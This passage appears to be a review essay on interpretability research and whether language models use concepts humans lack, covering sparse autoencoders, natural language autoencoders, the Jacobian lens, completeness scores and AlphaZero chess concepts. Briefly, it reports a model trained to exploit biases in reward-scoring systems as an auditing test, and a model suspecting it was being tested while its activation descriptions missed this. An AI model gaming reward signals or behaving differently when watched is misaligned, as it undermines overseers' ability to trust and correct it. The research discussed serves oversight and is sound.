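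Asking a language model whether a label seems right cannot replace this test. Zhang and colleagues also labelled sets of tokens that activated two features at once, and asked a language model whether each set captured what the two features had in common. The model's answer was yes for 38% of the sets that had a good rule and 37% of the others.

### A feature that nearly means "starts with b"

The same study contains a clear case of an approximate label. For each of the 26 letters, in each of the 36 autoencoders, Zhang and colleagues looked for the most specific feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. They counted the feature as a match if just 70% of the tokens it was active on started with the letter, yet only 5% of the 936 letter-autoencoder pairs had a match. Choosing the feature with the best overall fit instead also gave 5%.

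In the commonest case, which made up 55% of the pairs, the feature was active on nearly all of the letter's tokens but on many others too. Its median recall, the share of the letter's tokens that activate it, was 0.97, and it was 2.7 times as large as the letter. These figures give a rough value for its precision, the share of the feature's tokens that start with the letter. If L is the number of tokens that start with the letter, then

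precision ≈ (0.97 × L) / (2.7 × L) ≈ 0.36

This calculation uses medians, so individual features will differ. But it suggests that nearly two thirds of the tokens that activate a typical feature of this kind start with another letter. The feature for b, for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox".

An auditor could easily miss this, because people usually interpret a feature by looking at the examples that activate it most strongly. If those were words like "ball" and "bread", "starts with b" would be the natural label. The auditor might then test new words beginning with b, and nearly all of them would activate the feature. Neither check would turn up "getBean", because the strongest examples are not a random sample of the tokens that activate the feature, and testing more b-words measures only recall. A random sample would expose the mistake quickly, since at a precision of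 0.36 the chance that five random tokens all start with b is 0.36⁵, or about 0.6%.

Automatic scoring can miss the error too. A rule for the b feature had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The held-out samples contained a fixed number of tokens from each group, but most tokens in the full vocabulary do not activate the feature. Suppose a feature is active on 5% of the vocabulary, and a rule accepts 90% of those tokens and 10% of the rest. In a sample with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, 90% of the tokens the rule accepts are correct, compared with only 32% in the whole vocabulary.

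The features seem to respond to something like "the letter near the start". Each letter's feature was active on 25–90% of tokens with that letter in second place but not first, and on only 3–27% of tokens with it in neither place. Even this description is approximate. Zhang and colleagues tested four simple descriptions and the language model's own rule on the features that were too broad, and none had a median F1 above 0.65.

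Anyone can understand the concept "the letter near the start", so the example is not evidence of a concept that humans cannot grasp. The researchers also tested only isolated tokens, where only spelling and word meaning can show up, and they added the analysis of second letters after seeing their first results. Still, a probe on the same activations predicted a token's first letter with 95.8% accuracy. An auditor who relied on the probe would have correctly concluded that the activations contained this information, but would not have learned that the autoencoders' features grouped the tokens differently.

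### Natural Language Autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that translates a whole activation into a few paragraphs of text and then translates the text back into an activation. The method doesn't use a dictionary of features.

The method uses two modified copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of one of the words in its prompt and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its errors. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

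FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect.

This objective doesn't require readable text. The researchers got it by first training both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the passages that the activations came from. This alone gave an FVE of about 0.3–0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6–0.8. During the main training, a penalty discouraged the verbaliser from drifting too far from its earlier style. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. So the human vocabulary comes from the initial training on summaries and from the penalty.

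The two copies could still be passing information through a private code hidden in ordinary-looking sentences. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. These changes should have broken a code that depended on exact wording, but they reduced the FVE only slightly. Removing contradictory claims reduced it substantially. The researchers expected this, because that rewrite also removes information. It is still a problem for an auditor, who would be inclined to ignore those claims.

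The method can find things that nobody would have had an obvious reason to build a probe for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

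In another test, an AI agent had to find out why a model behaved oddly. The model's trainers had taught it to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score models during training. Sparse-autoencoder features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. That idea sometimes appeared in the descriptions, but only when the researchers applied the method at a suitable layer. In both cases, people already had the concepts to understand what the method revealed.

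The descriptions are unreliable in detail. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often right, and the researchers give these more weight. They could check the claims only against the input text, because nobody can directly check a model's internal reasoning.

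The descriptions can also leave out a familiar concept that the model is using. In one safety test, Claude sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the descriptions of activations right beside those words did not mention the suspicion.

The method necessarily leaves out whatever the verbaliser cannot express in fewer than 500 tokens. At an FVE of 0.6–0.8, the reconstruction misses 20–40% of the variance, and the description does not indicate what the missing part represents. A machine-unique concept might appear as a mixture of familiar themes, or not at all. Readers who sensibly trust broad, recurring themes could miss it more easily, because its only sign might be an odd or inconsistent detail.

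### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is a method for finding words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, immediately or later. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic developed it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A small change to an activation at one layer affects the model's final layer, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. A table of numbers called a Jacobian records how strongly each part of the final layer responds. The researchers computed Jacobians for 1,000 prompts and averaged them over prompts and positions:

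J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t), for all positions t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, the method multiplies it by J and then applies the model's own final step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of the activation. An activation may lead to a word in one prompt for incidental reasons, so J is averaged over many contexts to keep the tendency that holds across them.

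In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through the sentence, the lens showed "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones, although the model wrote neither word.

The basic lens has one direction for each token, so it cannot directly represent a concept that takes several tokens to express, though the researchers describe extensions for phrases. It also ranks the whole vocabulary for every activation, even one that no word describes. Because it averages linear effects, it can miss a representation that matters only in special circumstances or affects words nonlinearly.

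The lens covers only a small part of the model's activity. The "J-space" consists of the activations that a few lens directions, usually no more than 25, can combine to produce. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. Even for a concept with a familiar name, about 93% of the variance in its representation lay outside the J-space.

The small part inside J-space allowed the model to report the concept. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, then replaced that item's representation inside the network with another item's. The new item became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the J-space part, and in 5% when they swapped only the rest with equal strength.

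Much of the activity outside the J-space is probably ordinary. Anthropic notes that the J-space plays no part in most of what a model does, including speaking fluently, recalling simple facts and using correct grammar. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage that called for an adjective next. The model supplied one when asked for the next word, but "adjective" appeared among the lens's top words only when the researchers asked for the part of speech. The model had used the distinction both times, so the lens can miss a distinction the model is using even when people have a name for it. It would be even less likely to reveal one that has no name.

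### Do researchers find familiar concepts because they look for them?

Interpretability researchers keep finding concepts they recognise inside neural networks. This is surprising because networks can organise information in an enormous number of ways. Pierucci and colleagues call it a "Fermi paradox", after the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why nobody has seen extraterrestrial life if the universe has room for so much of it.

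Researchers commonly judge interpretability methods by whether someone can give the results a coherent label, even when the methods don't start from a human concept. The published findings are therefore a biased sample of what models represent, and the absence of unfamiliar concepts may reflect where researchers have looked more than what the models contain.

One could reply that if unfamiliar concepts were common, they should have turned up among the published examples of sparse autoencoder features. Nobody tells a sparse autoencoder which concepts to find, yet people can name most of the features in those examples.

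Zhang and colleagues' study gives this reply some support. They looked for pairs in which one feature was active mainly on tokens that also activated a broader one. When the broader feature was active on under 1% of tokens, 70% of the pairs they tested formed a hierarchy that people would recognise, such as features for Reuters and CNN under one for news media. When the broader feature was active on more than 10% of tokens, only 3% of pairs did. Of all the features that lay inside another, 87% were inside one this broad, so showing only the recognisable hierarchies would give a misleading picture of the dictionary.

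The reply also depends on counting a feature as nameable once it has a label. By that standard, 79% of the randomly chosen features were nameable, but only 26% were by the stricter test. Judging by the letter features, even some of that 26% may have passed because the scoring was lenient.

Researchers also choose methods that produce readable results. Some early natural language autoencoders produced garbled text that still carried information about the activations, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the training to prevent this. The change was reasonable, since an auditor can't use an unreadable description, and the garbled text may have been only a private code for ordinary ideas. But because of this change, the readability of the final descriptions is not evidence that the model's concepts are human ones.

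None of this shows that the unnamed features represent concepts unique to machines. The labelling model had only 30 activating tokens per feature and 20 words to describe them, so a person with more examples and more time might be able to explain many of the features it couldn't. Pierucci and colleagues' argument weakens the case for inferring that models' concepts are familiar from the familiar concepts found so far, but the results of a biased search don't show what an unbiased one would have found.

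Calling a feature meaningless because nobody can label it can hide the question of whether it represents a concept that humans lack. Zhang and colleagues studied 120 pairs of features that were active together much more often than chance would predict. For six pairs, the labelling model could not describe any pattern in the tokens that activated both features, even when the features were active together 18 times as often as chance would predict. The researchers write that such sets "mean nothing". They may be right, but the test showed only that one language model had failed to find a short rule.

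## Can an auditor show that something is missing without knowing what it is?

An auditor who cannot label a feature can still use residual accounting to estimate how much of the system the named concepts account for. The auditor doesn't know how many concepts the network contains, just as Caputo and Dunning's students didn't know how many words were in the grid. But the auditor can record all of the network's activations and outputs, try to rebuild them from the named concepts alone, and measure the shortfall.

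### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way to do this for classifiers. They split a network at one layer. The first part turns an image into activations, and the second part turns those activations into an answer. Each concept is a direction in the activations. For each patch of the image, they measure how strongly the activations point in each concept's direction and set weak values to zero. A small extra network learns to rebuild the activations from these measurements alone, and the second part of the original network answers from the rebuilt version.

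The completeness score compares the accuracy of these answers with that of the intact network:

η = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (full accuracy − chance)

Suppose the intact network is right 90% of the time, the version rebuilt from named concepts 70%, and guessing 50%. The score is (70 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.5, so the named concepts account for half of the network's advantage over guessing.

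A score of 0.5 does not mean the auditor has found half of the concepts. Yeh and colleagues describe a network that answers "yes" if an odd number of concepts are present, where each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. If there are ten concepts and the auditor knows nine, the tenth decides every case, so the auditor can do no better than guess. The score is 0 until the auditor adds the tenth concept, and then it is 1. In a network where several concepts carry the same information, leaving one out might not lower the score.

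The shortfall will also look too large if the extra network trains badly. The score compares both versions with the correct answers rather than with each other, so it can miss differences between them. Two versions that are each 90% accurate but make their mistakes on different images would disagree on 20% of images, yet the score would be 1. An auditor who wants to explain a network's mistakes should therefore measure how often the rebuilt version gives the same answer as the original.

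A perfect score does not show that the network uses the concepts, either. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that in the simplest case, with one yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no output, the main term of the score depends only on how consistently the output goes with the concept. A concept that always accompanies the network's real reason would therefore score as well on that term as the reason itself.

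Yeh and colleagues suggest that a high score can be a sign of unfamiliar concepts if an automatic search found the directions and people can't make sense of them. An auditor could calculate the score twice, once with every direction and once with only those that have tested names. In the example above, accuracies of 88% and 70% would give scores of 0.95 and 0.5. The difference would measure how much the network's accuracy depends on directions without tested names.

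### What sparse autoencoders leave out

The usual measure of what a sparse autoencoder misses is the share of the activations' variance that its reconstruction fails to capture. This share can be tiny even when the autoencoder misses a lot. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) explains that in many language models, a few activation values are so large that nearly all the variance lies along one direction. These values can be almost the same whatever the text says, and the autoencoder reproduces them nearly perfectly. If 99% of the variance lies along that direction and the autoencoder misses a third of the rest, it misses only 0.33% of the total.

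Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across the models for which they report the second figure, it ranged from 12% to 33%. Their dictionaries had only four times as many features as the activations had dimensions, so larger ones might miss less.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) investigated what the missing part consists of. They took more than 300 published autoencoders for three language models, subtracted each reconstruction from the original activation, and tried to predict the remaining error from that activation with a linear formula. Some formula has to work, because the activation completely determines the error, but they were surprised that a linear one did so well. It accounted for 15–72% of the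 variance in the error and 70–95% of the variance in the error's size. Larger autoencoders also mostly had large errors on the same words as smaller ones. An auditor can therefore predict where a dictionary will do badly without knowing what it has missed.

The linearly predictable part probably includes ordinary features that the dictionary has not learned yet. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which applies the same test to autoencoders for specialised text, starts from a similar hypothesis. The nonlinear part seems to be different. In the middle layers of two Gemma models, it stayed about the same size as the dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active features was fixed. A better procedure for choosing the active features reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Engels and colleagues also trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error.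 The one trained on the nonlinear part left more of the variance unexplained (59%, against 54% for the linear part), and its features were slightly harder to describe.

The part of the autoencoder's error that remains in larger dictionaries is an unreliable place to look for alien concepts, because the error includes the autoencoder's own mistakes as well as anything it left out. If the autoencoder wrongly activates a feature, the error contains a term that cancels that feature, and this term was never a concept in the model.

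The missing part affects behaviour. When researchers replace a model's activations with the reconstruction, the model predicts text less well. Engels and colleagues added back either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error, and each recovered some of the lost performance, roughly in proportion to its size. This is evidence that the nonlinear part is not just harmless noise, but the improvement could come from restoring a missing concept or from correcting a mistake in the reconstruction.

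### Accounting for behaviour

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) extends the accounting from activations at one layer to the steps a model takes to produce an output. The method builds a "replacement model" by substituting a network of sparse features for the parts of the original that process each word separately. Researchers can then graph how these features influence one another on a particular prompt. According to Knowledge Atlas, a website with notes on research papers, the largest replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts.

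The graphs also show where the explanation is incomplete. In *circuit-tracer*, a software package for making them, "error nodes" represent the activity that the features fail to reproduce. The software calculates how strongly each error node affects the features and the output, so an auditor can see how much of a particular answer depends on something unexplained. But the method copies the attention patterns from the model's original run. These patterns determine which earlier words the model draws on. If the model used an unfamiliar distinction only to set these patterns, the graph would include the results, but no error node would reveal the distinction.

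Choosing the same next word is also a lenient test. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small part of a model's computation, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce the most likely next words in its output distribution. An explanation could therefore predict those words well and still leave out most of the computation.

Backup components are also easy to miss. Suppose that either of two components is enough to make a model refuse a request. If researchers disable only one, the other still produces the refusal, so neither appears to matter. They can find both by disabling the pair and then restoring one at a time. If the refusal requires both components, disabling either one reveals its role, but restoring only one does not. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) therefore combines the two kinds of test.

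*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes another check, in which researchers remove the same components from the explanation and from the full model. If the model still works but the explanation does not, the explanation is missing something. The result can depend on how researchers remove a component. If a component's activation is the same for every test input, setting it to zero may ruin the output, but replacing it with its value from another input changes nothing.

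### Studying a representation before interpreting it

Residual accounting measures a shortfall but does not isolate a concept that someone could study. Pierucci and colleagues propose a protocol that starts with a particular pattern in the activations and leaves interpreting it until last. They also argue mathematically that there are more possible distinctions than finite descriptions, but only experiments can establish whether a trained model uses distinctions that people can't describe.

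The researcher first checks that the pattern recurs across prompts and datasets, and preferably that different methods find it. Next, the researcher changes the pattern and measures some outcome Y. If Z is the strength of the pattern, the test is whether

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

where "do" means that the researcher sets the value instead of waiting for it to occur. Any large enough disturbance can change what a model writes, so the researcher makes changes of the same size in random directions for comparison, and checks that the text is still fluent. The outcome does not have to be meaningful. Pierucci and colleagues give the example of a pattern that makes it more likely that the first and fifteenth words both contain the letter "a".

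The researcher then repeats the test on fresh data with a procedure fixed in advance, because a search through many patterns will produce coincidences. If someone tests 10,000 patterns that have no effect, with a 1% false alarm rate, about 100 of them will appear to have an effect.

The researcher interprets the pattern only after that, by comparing the labels that different methods give it. If the labels keep changing while the pattern's effects stay the same, the pattern may be a concept that people lack.

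Pierucci and colleagues call the protocol an abstract framework, not a complete method of discovery, and report no confirmed case. Their examples are all hypothetical, including a "latent attractor" that would pull the model's processing of unrelated inputs towards the same internal state.

### Problems with the protocol

The result can depend on the choice of random control. Engels and colleagues describe a study by Wes Gurnee, who found that replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction harmed a model more than random changes of the same size, which made the errors look peculiar. The effect disappeared in two later studies that used a different control, moving the activations along the difference between two real activations.

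A feature can also be important and repeatable but exist only because of how one autoencoder happened to train. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much worse the model's predictions became when they removed each one. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another autoencoder trained on the same data from a different random start. Among 50 features chosen at random, about 27 had no match.

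The dominant direction explains this. Each autoencoder builds that direction from a different set of features, and whatever else those features contain cancels out. Removing one feature upsets the cancellation and damages the reconstruction, which makes the feature look important. A researcher who used only one autoencoder could find such a feature on many prompts and confirm its effect on fresh data. Training a second autoencoder would expose the problem, so the protocol's recommendation to use independent methods should not be treated as optional. When Delisle and Tan handled the dominant direction separately, 73–99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models, but only 44–68% of features did across whole dictionaries.

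Comparing labels can produce both false positives and false negatives. A feature that mixes several ordinary concepts could have stable effects but get a different label each time, depending on which examples the labeller saw, and so look like a machine-unique concept. A real machine-unique concept might always get the same approximate label. The feature that nearly meant "starts with b" could have kept that label through many rounds of testing, and the protocol would not have flagged it as unfamiliar.

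### Features that correlate without causing

The protocol tests effects because a model might not use a feature that closely matches a concept, as with the "known entity" feature. Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, showed this with small networks trained on artificial languages, where they knew what each network had to track. One language was arithmetic with the operator first, as in "+ 2 3". To finish a sequence correctly, the network has to track how many more expressions the sequence needs.

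Menon and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that was active exactly when a sequence needed one more expression. If this feature controlled when the network stopped, forcing it to a high value should have made the network stop too early. They set it to its largest observed value, to zero, and to the negative of its largest value. With each setting, a sequence that needed eight more expressions still got eight. In a simple version of English, they found a feature active only on adjectives, and changing it had essentially no effect on how many adjectives the network wrote.

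Pythia-70m, a larger language model trained on ordinary text, shows a similar pattern. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that more of its features respond to plural nouns than affect the verb's form when researchers alter them.

These results don't prove that the networks never use the concepts. The arithmetic network completed the sequences correctly, so it must have kept track of the count somehow. It could have stored the count in more than one place, so that changing one copy made no difference. An auditor can conclude only that changing this feature does not change the behaviour.

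Menon and colleagues also found that their results depended heavily on how they trained the autoencoders. When the arithmetic network ran on activations reconstructed by one common type of autoencoder, it still produced valid sequences 99.9% of the time on average under one way of scaling the data, and 0% under another. The network was the same in both cases, so a large shortfall can come from the autoencoder. They proposed adding a term to the training that favours features with causal effects, and in early experiments this often produced features that were interpretable and influential.

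### Why the size of the residual can mislead

A dangerous concept can leave only a small residual if it rarely affects the output. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time, and named concepts reproduce its correct answers except in one case in 10,000, which depends on an unnamed concept. If guessing would be right half the time, the completeness score is 0.99975. Errors in those rare cases could still do the most harm. An auditor should therefore also calculate a separate score for high-stakes cases, though this requires knowing which cases those are.

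A large residual, by contrast, may be unimportant. Activations can vary in ways that later layers ignore, so an explanation could miss much of their variance with almost no effect on behaviour. Engels and colleagues also cite a suggestion by Leo Gao and colleagues that the error that remains however large the dictionary is might resemble random noise. An auditor therefore needs to measure the residual's effect on behaviour as well as its share of the variance.

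Even a perfect reconstruction is no evidence that the labels are right. A sparse autoencoder doesn't use its features' labels, so shuffling them all would not change the reconstruction.

To test the labels too, the auditor would have to work out each feature's value from its description and rebuild the activations from those values. For example, the label "starts with b" would give the word "getBean" a value of zero, even though the real feature is active on it. The wrong label would then show up as a worse reconstruction. Natural language autoencoders, which rebuild activations from text, already do something like this.

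### What an auditor can do without an interpretation

Residual accounting can show that the named concepts are not enough, once the auditor has ruled out a badly trained reconstruction. If the protocol works, it could also locate a particular pattern and measure some of its effects, but the auditor still couldn't tell from these results what the pattern means.

Predictions can be useful without an interpretation. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* describes a classifier that detects mistakes in a model's reasoning from the structure of its circuit-tracing graphs. The structures that signalled an error differed between kinds of task, so an auditor could not assume a warning sign from one task would work on another. The classifier also had to learn from reasoning steps already known to be right or wrong.

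To judge whether an unnamed pattern is harmful, an auditor also has to choose which outcomes to measure. An intervention can show that the pattern makes a model more likely to refuse requests or use a certain tool, but only if someone thought to measure those outcomes. If the pattern changes something nobody is measuring, it could pass every test as harmless.

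## Can people learn a machine's concept well enough to judge it?

An auditor who understood an unnamed pattern would have a better idea of which outcomes to measure. One way to understand it is to learn the concept from the system, much as ophthalmologists learned to see differences between men's and women's retinas. In the most ambitious attempt so far, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess concepts that the program AlphaZero had and human players lacked, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

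AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. Its neural network takes a position and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A search guided by those estimates then explores possible continuations and selects a move.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues had already used probes to find many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it was never trained on human games. Probes require labels, so Schut's group needed a method that could start without them.

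### Finding the direction behind a plan

The researchers began with positions in which the finished program and a slightly weaker version from late in its training preferred different moves. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports 3,974 such positions from 1,308 simulated games. Each disagreement might be due to something the program learned late, when it was already stronger than any human.

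For each position, the researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and several lines that it rated as clearly worse. They recorded the network's activations at every step of each line. If AlphaZero prefers a line because of some concept, the direction that represents the concept should be more active along that line than along the others. So they searched for a vector v that satisfies

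v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j), for every step t and every rejected line j

Here z⁺(t) is the activation at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻(t, j) is the activation at the same step of rejected line j. Among the vectors that satisfy these conditions, they took the one with the smallest ‖v‖₁, which favours vectors with few non-zero entries. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. (As printed, the conditions also hold for v = 0, so the actual calculation presumably required some minimum difference.)

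They checked the general approach on concepts people already have. For vectors representing the presence of a particular piece, the conditions held on 99% of new examples at layer 19 of the network. The figure was 92% for a set of strategic themes and 76% for concepts taken from the chess engine Stockfish.

Without labels, finding a vector is weak evidence of a concept. A vector at layer 19 has 16,384 entries, and one position supplies at most a few dozen conditions, so some vector will nearly always fit them. Schut and colleagues expected many of their vectors to represent known ideas or to apply only to the position they came from. Whether the method finds real concepts therefore depends on how it filters the vectors.

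### Filtering for teachable and novel concepts

The first filter tested whether another AI system could learn the concept. For each vector, the researchers collected "prototypes", other positions in which the same vector separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. As the student, they used an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the finished program on some of them and tested it on the rest.

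In the published examples, students trained on prototypes improved much more on new prototypes than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the prototype-trained students reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. They also improved more on random positions, so some of what they learned was not specific to the concept.

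This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers attribute the loss to the requirement that the student start below 20% agreement, so the figure does not measure what share of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable. The student was also an earlier version of its teacher, with the same architecture and the same kind of experience, so it may easily learn something that would be very hard for a person.

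The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network. They calculated the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions in the set. At layer 19 the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%. At layer 23 the rank was also higher for AlphaZero's games, but by less. The raw positions had almost equal ranks (728 and 730), so by this measure AlphaZero's games did not contain more varied positions.

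To score a single vector v, they tried to rebuild it from k of the directions found in each set of games:

novelty = (error using directions from human games) − (error using directions from AlphaZero's games)

They kept a vector only if this number was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

The novelty score has a serious weakness as a test of what people know. Both sets of directions come from AlphaZero's network, so the score compares how AlphaZero represents the positions in two collections of games. A grandmaster might understand a slow plan but rarely use it in a tournament, where time and energy are short, and the plan could then count as novel. The candidate vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which may have favored that side of the comparison.

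The researchers avoided human judgements of novelty because any chess idea resembles known ideas once someone puts it into words, so experts could argue forever about whether it is new. Their score does not settle that question either.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The preprint names the four participants (Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave) but reports their results anonymously. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first chose a move in every puzzle, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

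| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | In puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0 of 12, then 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4 of 12, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3 of 12, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 of 16, then 7 of 16 |

The players' combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the teaching to 24 of 52 (46%) after it. The journal version prints the last player's second score as 7 of 15 (47%), but the gain it lists, 6 percentage points, fits 7 of 16.

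The journal version also breaks the results down by concept. Players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which would put it about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error seems too small given their own counts. With eight gains and two losses, in whole puzzles, an ordinary standard error would be at least 0.32, which would put the average at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. The improvement might still be more than chance, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error implies.

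The researchers' claims became more cautious between the two versions. In 2023 they wrote that all the players "improve notably" and that top experts can learn the concepts. In 2025 they called the study a proof of concept and said the teaching might only have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves.

### What the grandmasters may have learned

One concept shows how much a player can learn this way and how hard it is to say what they have learned. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakens the area around Black's king, so the detour helps White even though it seems to waste time. In one continuation, White can then give up the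 queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice loses without the pawn move.

In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero prepared to advance a pawn that was sheltering its own king. The grandmaster missed AlphaZero's move in all four of the first puzzles but found it in two of the four new ones.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be clear what these examples have in common. They describe the concept as a mixture of improving one's pieces, restricting the opponent and exploiting weaknesses, but warn that this description may be incomplete. To learn more, they linked the new vectors to labelled human concepts that tend to occur in the same positions. This concept was linked to "space" and "recapture". But the full network contained 29% of all possible links, and a concept linked to so many others is hard to define by its links.

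The grandmaster could therefore apply a concept that neither they nor the researchers could define. That may be enough for playing chess. An auditor who learned a concept this way might recognise new cases of it, but would have trouble explaining to others what to look for.

It is also uncertain whether the players learned these particular concepts. Schut (2025) acknowledges in her doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, that the study had no baseline for how much the players would have improved on a concept they had not been taught. They may simply have learned to look for the kind of move a chess engine would play. She doubts that this effect was large, because top players already work with engines regularly, and adds that such general learning would be useful anyway. The puzzles before and after the teaching may also have differed in difficulty, which matters when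 there are only four of each.

The missing comparison resembles one in a standard that the British AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988. Under his "ultra-strong" criterion, a machine-learning system must teach what it has learned to a person, who must then perform better than someone who studied the training data alone. By this standard, a fair test of AlphaZero would include grandmasters who spent the same time studying the same positions without seeing its lines. Players can learn a good deal from AlphaZero without access to its activations. *Game Changer*, a book based on a study of its games, had already described its tendency to advance the pawns at the edges of the board.

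A second group could learn one set of concepts and take the test on another. If they improved as much as players tested on the concepts they had learned, the vectors would have contributed little to the improvement.

### Agreeing with AlphaZero

The scoring is also flawed because a player can choose AlphaZero's move without understanding it. One concept in the preprint involves controlling space instead of winning back lost material. In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster chose AlphaZero's pawn move and got credit for it, but had missed an important queen move in the plan behind it. After the teaching, the same player rejected AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle because of a reply by Black's rook. AlphaZero's analysis showed that the rook would be badly placed after that reply. Schut and colleagues conclude that the player did not learn this concept.

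Players could also understand the concept and still not get credit for it. After the teaching, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one. The researchers speculate that these players had learned the concept but trusted their older habits more.

Sometimes the grandmaster may have been right to disagree. In one level position, AlphaZero played a pawn move that led to a draw. The grandmaster accepted that the position was a draw but called the move "practically definitely a wrong move", because it removed any chance that a human opponent would go wrong. AlphaZero was trained against equally strong opponents, so its training gave it no incentive to distinguish an easy draw from a difficult one. Here the grandmaster criticised AlphaZero's move using a concept that the program apparently lacked.

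This is closer to what an auditor does than any of the scored answers, but under the study's rules, disagreeing with AlphaZero always counted as a failure.

### Inventing a word for the concept

The grandmasters learned from examples because nobody had words for the concepts. With a language model, researchers can try to create a word for a concept. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to teach a model a new word and then ask the model what the word means.

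A language model converts each word it reads into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers added one new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google. They put the word into requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" and paired each request with one answer that showed the intended concept and one that did not. They then trained only the new word's embedding, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, so that the word made answers showing the concept more likely.

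They tried seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and deliberately wrong answers, with 700 questions for training and 100 others for testing. To measure success, they compared the model's answers with its normal behaviour and with the training examples:

gap closed = (score with the word − normal score) / (score of training examples − normal score)

On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap. The exception was the word for long answers, which closed only 36%.

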